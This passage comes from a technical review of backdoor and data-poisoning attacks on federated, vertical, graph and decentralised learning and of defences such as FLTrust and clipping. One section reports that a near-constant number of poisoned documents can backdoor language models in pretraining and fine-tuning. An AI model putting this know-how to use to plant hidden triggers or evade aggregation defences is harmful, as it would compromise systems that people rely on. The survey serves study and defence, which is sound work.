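| 32 | 100% | 95.4% |

Without poison, clean accuracy was 97.4% at rank 8 and 96.6% at rank 32. The backdoor therefore lowered clean accuracy by about one point at either rank, or roughly one of the 116 test examples. The lower rank weakened the backdoor without increasing the loss in main-task accuracy, much as smaller image models learned backdoors less easily.

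Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, also found that higher ranks tended to make BERT-large, an older language model, more vulnerable to backdoors. They tested ranks from 4 to 512, and performance without poisoning stayed stable. They argue that a low-rank adapter can change in fewer directions during training, which makes it harder to learn the trigger separately from the main task. Random label errors, however, did more damage at low ranks. The comparison doesn't isolate rank completely, because they used a learning rate ten times higher for low ranks than for high ones.

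### A nearly constant number of poisoned samples

Zhao and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed in their sweeps, so the share and number of poisoned samples rose together. To tell which one matters, an experimenter has to change the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned samples the same.

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, kept the number of poisoned samples fixed and varied the dataset size for models that learn to match images with captions. With 300 poisoned samples, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 samples or 3 million, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With only 75 poisoned samples, it was just as strong in datasets of up to about a million samples but weaker at 2 and 3 million.

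In this test, Carlini and Terzis measured backdoor strength by the similarity between the model's internal representations of triggered images, because measuring the ASR reliably would have required many more training runs. In a separate test with 0.01% of the training data poisoned, the ASR was about 50%. None of their poisoned models was significantly less accurate on the main task.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained larger models on proportionally more text. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

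The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Because the larger models were also trained on more clean data, any greater vulnerability in them could have hidden some weakening of the attack by that data. But Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still mattered most.

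Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. Between 50 and 90 poisoned samples were enough to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger with an ASR above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. They also fitted formulas in which the number of poisoned samples needed for a given ASR grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. Under these formulas, a hundredfold larger dataset requires only about 10% to 20% more poisoned samples to reach an ASR of 80%. They warn that other formulas could fit the results equally well.

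The number of poisoned samples an attack needs is constant only with respect to dataset size. In one test, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number needed for an 80% ASR from 90 to 20. Model size can matter too. With five poisoned examples, Lelle's attack had an ASR of 0% on a model with 1.5 billion weights and 58% on one with 7 billion.

The effect of poisoning on clean performance was hard to judge without a model fine-tuned on clean data for comparison. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned, and tested it on 100 easy science questions. It scored 75%, compared with 95% for the original model and 50% for a version fine-tuned without poison. The fine-tuning itself had lowered the score, and the more varied data in the poisoned set may have reduced the damage.

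### Why these counts don't carry over to averaging

In centralised training, every step updates the same model, so each poisoned sample's effect stays in the weights and the next step builds on it. This may be why the number of poisoned samples matters. If that number is fixed, a larger dataset lowers the poisoned share and weakens the average push towards the backdoor per step, but it also means more steps. The two effects cancel if clean training doesn't undo the backdoor.

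In federated training, clients take their steps in parallel and the server averages the results. Suppose each poisoned sample moves a client's model one unit towards the backdoor, clean samples have no effect on it, and all clients count equally. With 100 poisoned samples in total, one pass over the data has this effect:

| Training set-up | Pooled poisoned share | Movement of the final model |
|---|---|---|
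| One model, 10,000 samples | 1% | 100 units |
| One model, 100,000 samples | 0.1% | 100 units |
| 10 clients with 1,000 samples each | 1% | 10 units |
| 10 clients with 10,000 samples each | 0.1% | 10 units |
| 100 clients with 1,000 samples each | 0.1% | 1 unit |

The last two rows have the same number of poisoned samples and the same poisoned share, but the effect differs tenfold. If existing clients collect more clean data, the number of poisoned samples predicts the result, as in centralised training. If more clean clients join, the effect shrinks in proportion to the poisoned share.

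Repeated rounds can make up for some of this dilution. Zhao and colleagues' clients trained on each poisoned sample 100 times. But clean clients also train in every round, and clean training can remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned samples at the start of fine-tuning, training on enough clean data afterwards reduced the ASR to nearly zero. In their pretraining tests, clean training weakened the backdoor more slowly.

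The order of the steps may also matter. Souly and colleagues found that models needed more poisoned samples in total when each batch contained many of them. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of poisoned steps one after another. If so, concentrating the poison on one client should help the attack, because that client would take more poisoned steps in a row before the server averages. Zhao and colleagues found that spreading the poison across clients worked better, so any such benefit was smaller than the loss from averaging.

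Neither Zhao and colleagues nor *ProtegoFed* kept the number of poisoned samples fixed while increasing the amount of clean data. A federated version of this test would need two sweeps, one that adds clean samples to the existing clients and one that adds new clean clients. If the simple calculation is right, the ASR should fall much less in the first sweep than in the second.

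## Vertical, graph and decentralised federated learning

In the experiments described so far, each client held complete samples with their labels, and a server averaged the clients' models. In vertical federated learning, clients instead hold different features of the same people, and usually only one client knows the labels. In graph federated learning, the samples are networks, such as molecules. In decentralised federated learning, clients average their models with their neighbours' instead of sending them to a server. These differences affect what a malicious client can poison and what the poisoning rate measures.

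### How vertical learning works

Suppose an insurance company wants to predict risk from its customers' health records and activity data. A healthcare centre holds the records, the maker of a fitness tracker holds the activity data, and only the insurer knows the outcomes to predict. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, use a similar example to explain how such participants, usually called parties, train together:

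1. The insurer picks a batch of customers and sends their IDs to the other parties.
2. Each party runs its own network, the bottom model, on its data about those customers. It sends back the output, a list of numbers called an embedding.
3. The insurer joins the embeddings and feeds them to a top model, which makes the prediction.
4. The insurer compares the predictions with the true labels and updates the top model. It also sends each party the gradient for that party's embeddings, which the party uses to update its bottom model.

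With $K$ parties, the prediction for one customer is

$$\hat y = g\big(f_1(x^{1}),\, f_2(x^{2}),\, \dots,\, f_K(x^{K})\big)$$

where $x^{k}$ is party $k$'s data about the customer, $f_k$ is its bottom model and $g$ is the top model. All parties also take part in every later prediction, so a malicious party can supply the trigger itself.

In vertical federated learning, an attacker's influence depends on how much the top model relies on the attacker's embedding. The parties' bottom models are not averaged, so honest parties don't dilute a malicious one as they do under FedAvg.

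In vertical federated learning, each party holds some of the features of every sample. If one party alters its features in 1% of the samples, then 1% of all samples are partly poisoned, so the local poisoning rate equals the poisoned share of the pooled data. But papers still use different denominators, and some report only the poisoned share of the target class.

### Why missing labels limit poisoning

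In the sketch experiment, malicious clients could relabel a star as a donut. A party without labels can't do this. If it added a trigger to randomly chosen samples in a ten-class dataset, only about a tenth of them would belong to the target class. The trigger would then be uncorrelated with the label, so training would not push the top model to respond to it.

Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, point out that a backdoor attack in this setting has to be clean-label, because only the server holds the labels. The attacker therefore has to find samples that already belong to the target class and poison those, which caps the poisoning rate. In CIFAR-10, each class makes up a tenth of the data, so the rate can't exceed 10%. In CIFAR-100, the limit is 1%.

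Correct labels also make the backdoor harder to learn. If a picture of a truck contains the trigger but is labelled "truck", the model can classify it from the truck alone and ignore the trigger. Attackers in vertical learning avoid this problem by changing the features that accompany the label, and the method they use affects how much clean accuracy falls.

### Two attacks named BadVFL

Two 2023 papers use the name BadVFL for different attacks. In *BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023), the attacker makes the model classify source-class samples with a trigger as the target class. The attacker first estimates the training labels using a small labelled dataset, then alters some target-class samples so that their embeddings resemble those of source-class samples with the trigger. If the top model can't distinguish these embeddings, it gives both the target label.

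In the main experiments, two parties each held half of every image, or half of the features in Criteo, a dataset for predicting clicks on advertisements. CINIC-10 is a larger image set with ten classes. The table gives ASR and clean accuracy for different poisoned shares of the target class:

| Poisoned share of the target class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – / 81% | – / 74% | – / 73% | – / 71% |
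| 1% | 61% / 81% | 47% / 73% | 55% / 73% | 58% / 74% |
| 5% | 72% / 80% | 64% / 71% | 61% / 71% | 70% / 73% |
| 10% | 85% / 77% | 78% / 70% | 74% / 69% | 79% / 67% |
| 50% | 93% / 70% | 84% / 60% | 82% / 62% | 88% / 63% |

The trade-off is much steeper here than in the sketch experiment, and it gets worse as the share rises. On CIFAR-10, going from 1% to 5% raised the ASR by 11 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1, while going from 10% to 50% raised the ASR by only 8 points and lowered clean accuracy by 7. Differences of a few points may be noise, since two of the poisoned Criteo models were more accurate than the clean one.

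Naseri and colleagues attribute the loss of main-task accuracy to the attack making the embeddings of the source and target classes similar, so that the top model also confuses ordinary images of the two classes. They add that the poison has a large effect on the main task because the attacker supplies half of the features in these runs.

A test of timing fits this explanation, since clean accuracy fell when the attack succeeded in merging two classes, not simply when poisoning lasted longer. The test poisoned 10% of the target class on CIFAR-10 and started the backdoor at different points in a 100-round run. Starting at round 60 gave an ASR of 85% and a clean accuracy of 77%. Starting at round 10 allowed 90 rounds of poisoning, but the ASR was only 35% and clean accuracy stayed at 81%. The attacker's label estimates were still poor at round 10, so the attacker probably altered many samples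 from the wrong classes.

But confusion between two classes can't explain all of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-100. The source and target classes make up 2% of the test set, so misclassifying every image in both would lower accuracy by at most 2 points. The measured loss was 4 points with 10% of the target class poisoned and 14 points with 50% poisoned, or 250 of the 50,000 training images. One possible reason is that the attack also adjusts the attacker's bottom model, which processes images of every class. Moving the embeddings of two classes closer together may make the model's embeddings less useful for the other 98.

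The attack in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (Xuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lowers accuracy much less. The attacker knows one target-class sample and identifies others by comparing the gradients it receives. It replaces its features for those samples with those of randomly chosen samples and adds the trigger. The attacker's half of a sample might then show a frog with the trigger, while the other half still shows a truck and the label remains "truck". For the attacker's half, this has nearly the same effect as changing the label.

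With 1% of all training samples poisoned, the results on two sets of photographs, a set of breast-tissue images and a set of film reviews were:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.96% | 80.69% | 94.98% |
| ImageNet | 79.63% | 79.47% | 93.15% |
| Breast-tissue images | 91.90% | 89.52% | 99.11% |
| IMDB film reviews | 85.62% | 85.01% | 98.97% |

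When the attacker added the trigger without swapping the features, the ASR on CIFAR-10 fell sharply to 46.16%, while clean accuracy stayed almost the same.

On ImageNet, the ASR fell once the attacker poisoned more than 3% of the samples. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the growing number of wrong features, which lead the top model to rely more on the other party. Xie and colleagues also saw the ASR rise and then fall under FedAvg, but there the attackers had ruined the global model, whereas in vertical learning the top model can give the attacker's embedding less weight.

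The two papers' poisoning rates can describe the same number of poisoned images despite differing tenfold, because 10% of the target class in CIFAR-10 is 500 images, or 1% of the training set. At that level, Naseri and colleagues measured an ASR of 85% and an accuracy loss of 4 points, while Xuan and colleagues measured 95% and 0.3 points. Their training settings and top models differed, so the type of attack may not explain the whole gap. Still, the attack that deliberately merges two classes would be expected to lose more accuracy.

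In a theoretical analysis of the loss of accuracy, Lee and colleagues show that poisoned embeddings can keep training from converging to a stationary point of the clean loss. The gap is proportional to how much the attackers disturb the gradients. The damage therefore depends on the strength of the disturbance, which the number of poisoned samples alone doesn't determine.

### Amplification with a fixed poisoning rate

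In *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2021) studied a system that encrypts the messages between parties. The attacker can't read the gradient for an individual sample, but it can replace one encrypted gradient with another. It replaces each triggered sample's gradient with that of a known target-class sample, multiplied by an amplification factor $\gamma$. The attacker's bottom model then learns as if the triggered sample had the target label, although the real label never changes.

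Liu, Zou and colleagues poisoned about 1% of the samples throughout (600 of 60,000 for handwritten digits and 100 of 10,000 for the CIFAR datasets) and varied only the amplification factor. The backdoor worked more than 90% of the time in some settings, and main-task accuracy stayed high over a range of factors. When the factor was too large, the backdoor still worked but the main task failed. They chose a factor of 10 for their later experiments because both tasks worked well at that value.

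The mixed gradient of a single client helps to explain this. If clean and poisoned samples have gradients of similar size, the poisoned part has this weight relative to the clean part:

$$\frac{\gamma\, p}{1-p}$$

With $p = 0.01$, a factor of 10 gives the poisoned samples about 0.1 times the total weight of the clean ones, the same as six poisoned samples in an ordinary batch of 64. A factor of 100 gives the two groups equal weight. Poisoning 1% of the samples can therefore affect the attacker's bottom model like a much higher poisoning rate, much as enlarged updates do under FedAvg.

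The attacker can also send random embeddings for the poisoned samples, so that the top model doesn't learn to link them to their true labels. Xuan and colleagues tested an earlier version of gradient replacement and attributed its larger accuracy losses, 3.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.6 on ImageNet, to these random embeddings. The ASR was only 44% on CIFAR-10 and 19% on ImageNet, so the method doesn't reliably reach the success rates in the original experiments.

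### What BVBench found

In August 2026, Zhao, Lu and colleagues released BVBench, a benchmark that runs nine backdoor attacks on vertical federated learning under the same training settings. They argue that most earlier findings do not hold under realistic conditions. Earlier studies usually cut images in half, whereas five of the six datasets in BVBench have features that could plausibly come from different organisations.

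The benchmark scores clean accuracy with macro-F1, which gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. Its ASR is an average over all classes of input, *including* the target class. When every class serves as the target in turn, a trigger with no effect has an average ASR of one divided by the number of classes, because the model assigns each input to exactly one class. The table lists that baseline next to results for both BadVFL attacks and for BackSplitVFL, which adds its trigger directly to the embedding. The three attack columns give ASR and then clean accuracy:

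| Dataset | ASR of a trigger with no effect | Clean accuracy, no attack | BadVFL (Naseri) | BadVFL (Xuan) | BackSplitVFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 76.5% | 15.5% / 76.4% | 57.2% / 76.1% | 88.0% / 76.4% |
| Satellite images | 25% | 66.8% | 7.9% / 53.4% | 26.2% / 65.8% | 100% / 57.2% |
| KUHAR (motion sensors) | 5.6% | 62.9% | 5.3% / 62.3% | 6.8% / 39.0% | 72.1% / 60.6% |
| PTB-XL (heart recordings) | 20% | 43.9% | 20.4% / 41.6% | 73.6% / 40.9% | 98.8% / 40.4% |
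| Vehicle sensors | 33.3% | 83.5% | 36.6% / 83.7% | 93.3% / 83.7% | 87.6% / 83.6% |
| NUS-WIDE (web photos) | 50% | 78.4% | 49.9% / 78.2% | 99.2% / 78.0% | 82.0% / 78.1% |

The attack by Naseri and colleagues scores near or below the baseline on every dataset. The scoring may be partly responsible for this apparently complete failure to reproduce their results, because it averages over source classes and they designed the attack for only one. On CIFAR-10, an attack that worked on 85% of one source class and had no effect on the others would raise the average by only about 8 points, from 10% to 18%. The measured average is 15.5%, not far below that.

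The attack by Xuan and colleagues dropped from 95% to 57% on CIFAR-10, which is harder to attribute to scoring. Their main experiments used a single-layer top model, and they had already found that deeper top models weakened the attack on this dataset. BVBench uses a two-layer top model, a different optimiser and a quarter as many passes over the data. It also reuses settings chosen for CIFAR-10 on all the other datasets, so low scores on those datasets may partly reflect poor tuning.

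On the vehicle and NUS-WIDE data, six of the nine attacks had an ASR above 80% and changed clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A vertical backdoor can therefore succeed with almost no loss of main-task accuracy, even with realistic features.

The pattern on KUHAR is nearly the opposite. Four attacks lowered clean accuracy by more than 20 points while their ASR stayed below 8%. VILLAIN caused the largest drop, from 62.93% to 12.43%, with an ASR of 0.04%. BackSplitVFL had the highest ASR on this dataset and lowered clean accuracy by only 2.3 points. A large accuracy loss can therefore come from a failed attack rather than from a strong backdoor.

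The size of these losses is uncertain, though. Clean accuracy on KUHAR averages about 46% under the nine attacks, but the paper's comparison of defences lists 62.81% for the same attacks without a defence. The 62.81% figure may come from models trained without an attack.

BVBench mostly keeps each attack's original settings and doesn't vary the poisoning budget, so its results can't confirm or refute the steep trade-off in Naseri and colleagues' sweep. Testing that trade-off would require running the benchmark with several poisoning budgets for each attack.

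A backdoor attack can weaken when the attacker knows the labels less accurately. For LFBA, which infers labels from gradients, lowering label quality by 20% on the vehicle data could reduce the ASR by more than 25%. On the satellite images, LFBA failed even with perfect labels. Most attacks on that dataset worked best when the target was the most common class, so a study that picks a common target may overstate the general risk.

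Zhao, Lu and colleagues argue that no existing attack is feasible in practice, because each requires some knowledge of the task that the party with the labels need not share. Whether this holds depends on how much a participant can learn in a particular collaboration. In their example, a fitness-tracker company might well guess that an insurer wants to predict risk, but it would still need to know which customers belonged to which class.

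On the satellite images, the ASR also depended strongly on the number of parties. The attacker supplied half of the top model's inputs when there were two parties and 6.25% when there were sixteen. Attacks that changed the embedding directly tended to do better than those that changed the raw data, whose triggers may weaken in the bottom model. Two attackers with the same target helped each other, while two with different targets interfered with each other.

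A single final score may also be unrepresentative. During one attack on the vehicle data, the ASR fell from 100% to 0% between consecutive passes over the data and returned to 100% two passes later.

### Graph neural networks

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, like the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network repeatedly combines the features of each node with those of its neighbours, then pools the results to classify the whole graph. *More is Better (Mostly)* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studied backdoors in federations where each client holds its own labelled graphs. Two datasets contained molecules, and a third, TRIANGLES, contained artificial graphs in ten classes.

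Malicious clients in graph federated learning can change labels, unlike those in vertical learning. They choose some nodes in a graph, rewire the connections between them into a fixed random pattern, and give the graph the target label. In this study, "poisoning intensity" means the local poisoning rate. The server averages the clients' models with equal weights.

Xu and colleagues compared an attack in which a single malicious client used a whole trigger with one in which several malicious clients each used a different piece of it, as in the attack by Xie and colleagues. On the TRIANGLES dataset, higher poisoning intensity raised the attack success rate (ASR) of both attacks. It also lowered clean accuracy under the split-trigger attack, more so with three malicious clients out of five than with two, but caused no obvious drop under the single-client attack.

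One suggested explanation is that more poisoned data changes more of the weights that the main task depends on, while a majority of honest clients can protect that task. A simpler explanation is the poisoned share of all clients' data combined, because at any given intensity three malicious clients contribute about three times as many mislabelled graphs as one.

At their standard intensity of 20%, they measured the loss of clean accuracy for three types of graph network on all three datasets. Averaging the nine results for each attack gives:

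| Attack | Malicious clients, of 5 | Approximate pooled poisoned share | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trigger, made of two pieces | 1 | 4% | 1.8 points |
| Whole trigger, made of three pieces | 1 | 4% | 2.3 points |
| Split trigger, two pieces | 2 | 8% | 2.2 points |
| Split trigger, three pieces | 3 | 12% | 2.9 points |

The losses are small, and the poisoned share explains only part of them. Between the first two rows, the loss grew by half a point although the number of malicious clients stayed the same. For the split trigger, adding a third malicious client increased the loss in six of the nine comparisons and reduced it in the other three.

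The size of the trigger affected the ASR more than the poisoning intensity did. With two malicious clients and a split trigger, increasing the size of each piece from 15% to 30% of the average graph raised the ASR from 9% to 80%. Clean accuracy did not change significantly. A larger trigger is probably easier to tell apart from ordinary connections, so the model can learn the backdoor without misclassifying clean graphs.

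An earlier study of centralised graph training found that clean accuracy fell as triggers grew larger. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference between centralised and federated training to averaging, which weakens the backdoor's influence on the main task. The comparison concerns trigger size, so it doesn't show that averaging protects accuracy as the *poisoned share* rises. The split-trigger results from Xu and colleagues suggest that such protection is incomplete.

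Dilution otherwise works much as it does for images. When the federation grew from 5 to 10 and then 20 clients, a lone attacker's ASR fell sharply, while the split-trigger attack's ASR held steady because the fraction of malicious clients stayed the same.

With 100 clients in total, the ASR of the split-trigger attack on the most vulnerable of the three networks rose from 6.89% with five malicious clients to 20.49% with 20. On the other two networks it stayed below 10%, which is about the rate expected from random guessing among ten classes. With 20 malicious clients, around 4% of all graphs were poisoned. That share was enough for a strong backdoor in some language-model experiments but had little effect here.

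### Averaging with neighbours

In decentralised learning, each client trains its model, exchanges it with connected clients, and averages the models it receives. Poison from one client reaches the others only through these connections. The local poisoning rate means the same as before, but the malicious-client fraction and the pooled poisoned share no longer measure how much poison reaches each client. Decentralised learning also has no single global model, so researchers have to average the ASR over clients.

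Consider 40 clients in a ring, each averaging its model equally with those of its two neighbours. As in the earlier one-dimensional model, 0 means no backdoor and 1 means a complete one. Suppose malicious clients always stay at 1, and honest training removes 5% of the backdoor after each averaging step. Far from the other attackers, an honest client at distance $d$ from a malicious one then settles at approximately

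$$s_d \approx 0.67^{\,d}$$

This gives 0.67 for a direct neighbour, 0.14 at five steps and 0.02 at ten. If ten of the 40 clients are malicious, their positions make a large difference:

| Network and position of the ten attackers | Average position of honest clients |
|---|---|
| All 40 clients average together, as with a server | 0.83 |
| Ring, attackers evenly spaced | 0.79 |
| Ring, attackers all next to one another | 0.14 |

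In every row, 25% of clients are malicious. When the attackers are evenly spaced around the ring, every honest client is within two steps of an attacker, and the ring offers hardly any more protection than a central server. When the attackers are grouped together, most honest clients are far from them, and clean training removes most of the backdoor before it reaches those clients.

*DBA-DFL* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in real training. On CIFAR-10, the ASR of the split-trigger attack dropped significantly when attackers were unevenly spread over the network. In another test, one client trained its model to label a picture of a shark as a ship. The further another client was from this attacker, the less its model learned the error.

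Most of the comparisons used 40 clients, ten of them malicious and placed at random. On a ring, the split-trigger attack had an attack success rate of 65.6% with one training algorithm and 71.2% with another. Using the whole trigger on every malicious client raised these rates to 78.2% and 76.4%. The split trigger may do worse because pieces held by distant attackers fade before they can combine in one model.

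Their own attack groups nearby attackers and gives each group a complete set of pieces. On the ring, its ASR was 80.1% with the first algorithm and 83.1% with the second. With the first algorithm, the ASR rose to 89.3% on a clique ring, in which small groups of fully connected clients form a larger ring. For every number of attacker groups they tried, the ASR was 6 to 11 points higher on the clique ring than on the plain one. Paths are shorter in a clique ring, so the poison passes through fewer honest clients.

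These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the poisoning rate because Liu, Xiao and colleagues kept the total number of poisoned pixels equal across attacks, so the number of poisoned samples differed. They report little about clean accuracy except that it varied slightly with the size of the trigger pieces. A sparse network may also make it harder for distant clients to share what they learn about the main task, so an experimenter would need an unpoisoned run on the same network to measure how much the backdoor itself lowers main-task accuracy.

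## How defences change the trade-off

In most of the experiments so far, only the ordinary training of honest clients counteracted a backdoor. A server can also defend the model by discarding suspicious updates, limiting how far any update moves the model, or retraining the model on clean data. The poisoning rate then matters in another way, because a higher rate usually makes a client's update look less like an honest one. Some defences also lower clean accuracy, even when nobody attacks.

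### The attacker's cost and the defender's cost

The attacker's trade-off is how much clean accuracy falls as the ASR rises, while the defender's is how much clean accuracy the server loses by lowering the ASR. Measuring both takes four runs: no attack or defence, attack only, defence only, and both together.

*Defending the Edge* includes such a set for CIFAR-10, using a fixed-pattern attack. One of the defences it tests is the robust learning rate (RLR), in which the server reverses its step for any weight where too few clients agree on the direction:

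| | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.71% | 88.23% | 94.35% |
| RLR | 79.26% | 76.24% | 2.18% |

The backdoor lowered clean accuracy by 0.48 percentage points, while the RLR defence lowered it by 9.45 points even without an attack. Under attack, the protected model was 12 points less accurate than the unprotected, backdoored model, so anyone comparing them on clean accuracy alone would choose the backdoored one. If a paper reports only the protected model's 76.24% accuracy under attack, readers can't tell whether the attack or the defence caused the loss.

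### Update deviation

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, describe an attack by its update deviation $\delta$, the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one:

$$\delta = \left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}\big[\bar\Delta_{\text{honest}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\bar\Delta_{\text{malicious}}\big] \right\rVert_2$$

Each bar is an average over that group's clients in one round, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the random data that clients might hold. In a model with two weights, an average honest update of (3, 1) and an average malicious update of (3, 5) give a deviation of 4.

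The mixed gradient of a single client links $\delta$ to the local poisoning rate $p$. Suppose every client takes one step with learning rate $\eta$, and the malicious clients' clean samples resemble everyone else's. An honest client moves by $-\eta\, g_{\text{clean}}$ and a malicious one by $-\eta\,[(1-p)\,g_{\text{clean}} + p\,g_{\text{backdoor}}]$. Subtracting gives

$$\delta = \eta\, p\, \lVert g_{\text{backdoor}} - g_{\text{clean}} \rVert_2$$

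A client that poisons 50% of its data deviates ten times as far as one that poisons 5%. Over many steps the deviation is no longer proportional to the poisoning rate, but a higher rate usually still means a larger deviation. This fits the sweep in *Defending the Edge*, where the defended model's attack success rate was lowest at the highest local poisoning rate. Enlarging an update also increases $\delta$, even if the client poisoned very little of its data.

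Filtering works best on updates that deviate greatly from the rest. Honest updates differ because clients hold different data, so a filter can reliably detect a malicious update only if that update lies outside this normal variation.

Fine-tuning works best on small deviations. The server trains the averaged model $w$ on a small clean dataset, which gives a model $w_{\text{clean}}$, and then moves all or part of the way towards it:

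$$w' = (1-\lambda)\,w + \lambda\, w_{\text{clean}}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

If the backdoor changed the weights only slightly, a little training on clean data can undo it. A larger change takes more training, which can overwrite much of what the model learned from the clients if the clean dataset is small.

Suppose a filter stops every backdoor with a deviation above $\delta_1$, and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with a deviation below $\delta_2$. If $\delta_2$ is smaller than $\delta_1$, a backdoor with a deviation between the two may survive both defences. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences leaves no such gap because its $\delta_2$ is at least as large as its $\delta_1$.

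However, $\delta$ describes a single round, and a backdoor can grow over hundreds of rounds. The value of $\delta$ also doesn't depend on the number of malicious clients, although eight can move the global model much further than one. A small $\delta$ therefore doesn't guarantee that the finished model's backdoor is weak.

Syros and colleagues found that filters often fail at low poisoning rates. At a data poisoning rate of 1.25%, none of the seven existing defences they tested protected the model in every one of the ten training settings where the attack worked well. Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to their neighbours, accepted poisoned updates because they were so similar to honest ones. The coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of each weight across clients, failed for the same reason.

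Their own defence, DROP, uses different methods for high and low poisoning rates. The server catches heavily poisoned updates by sorting updates into two clusters and tracking which clients repeatedly land in the suspicious one. It then trains a clone of the model to match the accepted clients' average predictions on synthetic images, which is meant to remove the effect of any poisoned updates it missed. With DROP, the average ASR across the ten settings was 1.93%.

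### Clipping and noise

Sun and colleagues tested an early defence in their 2019 study of handwritten digits. The server sets a maximum length $M$ and shortens any update that exceeds it:

$$\tilde\Delta_k = \frac{\Delta_k}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert \Delta_k \rVert_2 / M\right)}$$

If the server clips updates to a maximum length of $M = 5$, an update 50 units long shrinks to a tenth of its length, and one 4 units long stays the same. The server can then add a little random noise to the weights, which obscures small changes, including some that create a backdoor. Sun and colleagues found that clipping and noise weakened backdoors without lowering overall performance. However, the attackers in their experiments enlarged their updates, and such updates are the easiest for clipping to counter.

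On FEMNIST, Dao and colleagues found that clipping cut the ASR of a single attack with enlarged updates from 87.6% to 0.5%. For an attack with ordinary updates over 300 rounds, the ASR was 65.2% without clipping and 66.9% with it. Clipping leaves the poison in an update of normal length almost unchanged.

A smaller $M$ would shorten those updates too, but it would shorten honest clients' updates just as much. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a limit tight enough to stop the strong attacker they study would greatly reduce the model's accuracy.

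### FLTrust

Clipping ignores an update's direction. FLTrust uses both length and direction, and gives the server its own example of what a clean update looks like. Perifanis and Pavlidis tested it on their sketch classifier, with 1,000 clean sketches left over from the model's original central training. Each round works as follows:

1. The server trains a copy of the current model on its clean sketches, in the same way that clients train. The resulting change is the trusted update, $\Delta_0$.
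2. It gives each client's update $\Delta_k$ a trust score $s_k$, the cosine of the angle between that update and the trusted one. Negative scores become zero.
3. It rescales every client's update to the length of the trusted update.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

As formulas:

$$s_k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert_2\,\lVert\Delta_0\rVert_2}\right), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\sum_k s_k\, \frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert_2}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert_2}\, \Delta_k}{\sum_k s_k}$$

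An update in the same direction as the trusted one scores 1, and one at right angles to it scores 0. If every client scores 0, the server applies its own update. A client can't gain influence by enlarging its update or overstating the size of its dataset.

The triggered backdoor gave these results, with the same malicious clients and local poisoning rate of 20% as in the undefended runs:

| Malicious clients | Their weight: FedAvg → FLTrust | ASR: FedAvg → FLTrust | Clean accuracy: FedAvg → FLTrust |
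|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | – | 0.42% → 0.47% | 97.64% → 97.62% |
| 1 of 10 | 9.8% → 5.1% | 0.73% → 0.62% | 97.64% → 97.62% |
| 3 of 10 | 34.3% → 18.2% | 21.87% → 1.76% | 97.34% → 97.52% |
| 5 of 10 | 50.1% → 26.6% | 31.27% → 4.02% | 97.10% → 97.46% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% → 100% | 54.71% → 50.20% | 96.84% → 96.48% |

FLTrust removed most of the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy when up to half the clients were malicious. The small gains in clean accuracy with three and five malicious clients are about the size of the measurement error.

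With three malicious clients, FLTrust roughly halved their weight but cut the ASR to about a twelfth. Perifanis and Pavlidis think rescaling the updates also helped. The ASR also falls disproportionately at low malicious weights under FedAvg, where a weight of 9.8% had barely affected it.

FLTrust never gave any client a score of zero, so some poison entered the model in every round. With five malicious clients, the ASR was still rising slowly at the end, from 3.00% at round 40 to 4.02% at round 50. The defence may therefore have only delayed this backdoor, and a longer run would be needed to find out.

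FLTrust barely helped when all ten clients were malicious. Most of each client's data was still clean, so their updates partly agreed with the trusted update and received an average score of 0.25. The scores only set the clients' weights relative to one another, so if every client has the same score, the scores cancel out and leave a plain average of rescaled poisoned updates.

Against label flipping by three clients, FLTrust lowered the ASR from 12.60% to 0.80% and raised clean accuracy from 96.48% to 97.64%. Label flipping lowers accuracy directly, so stopping it recovers the loss. A backdoor with an artificial trigger causes little loss, so any reduction in accuracy from the defence itself is more noticeable.

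### Filtering combined with fine-tuning

Fenaux and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious. Their attacker knows exactly how the server's defence works and sees every honest update before sending its own. Few real attackers would know this much, but a defence that stops such an attacker should also stop weaker ones.

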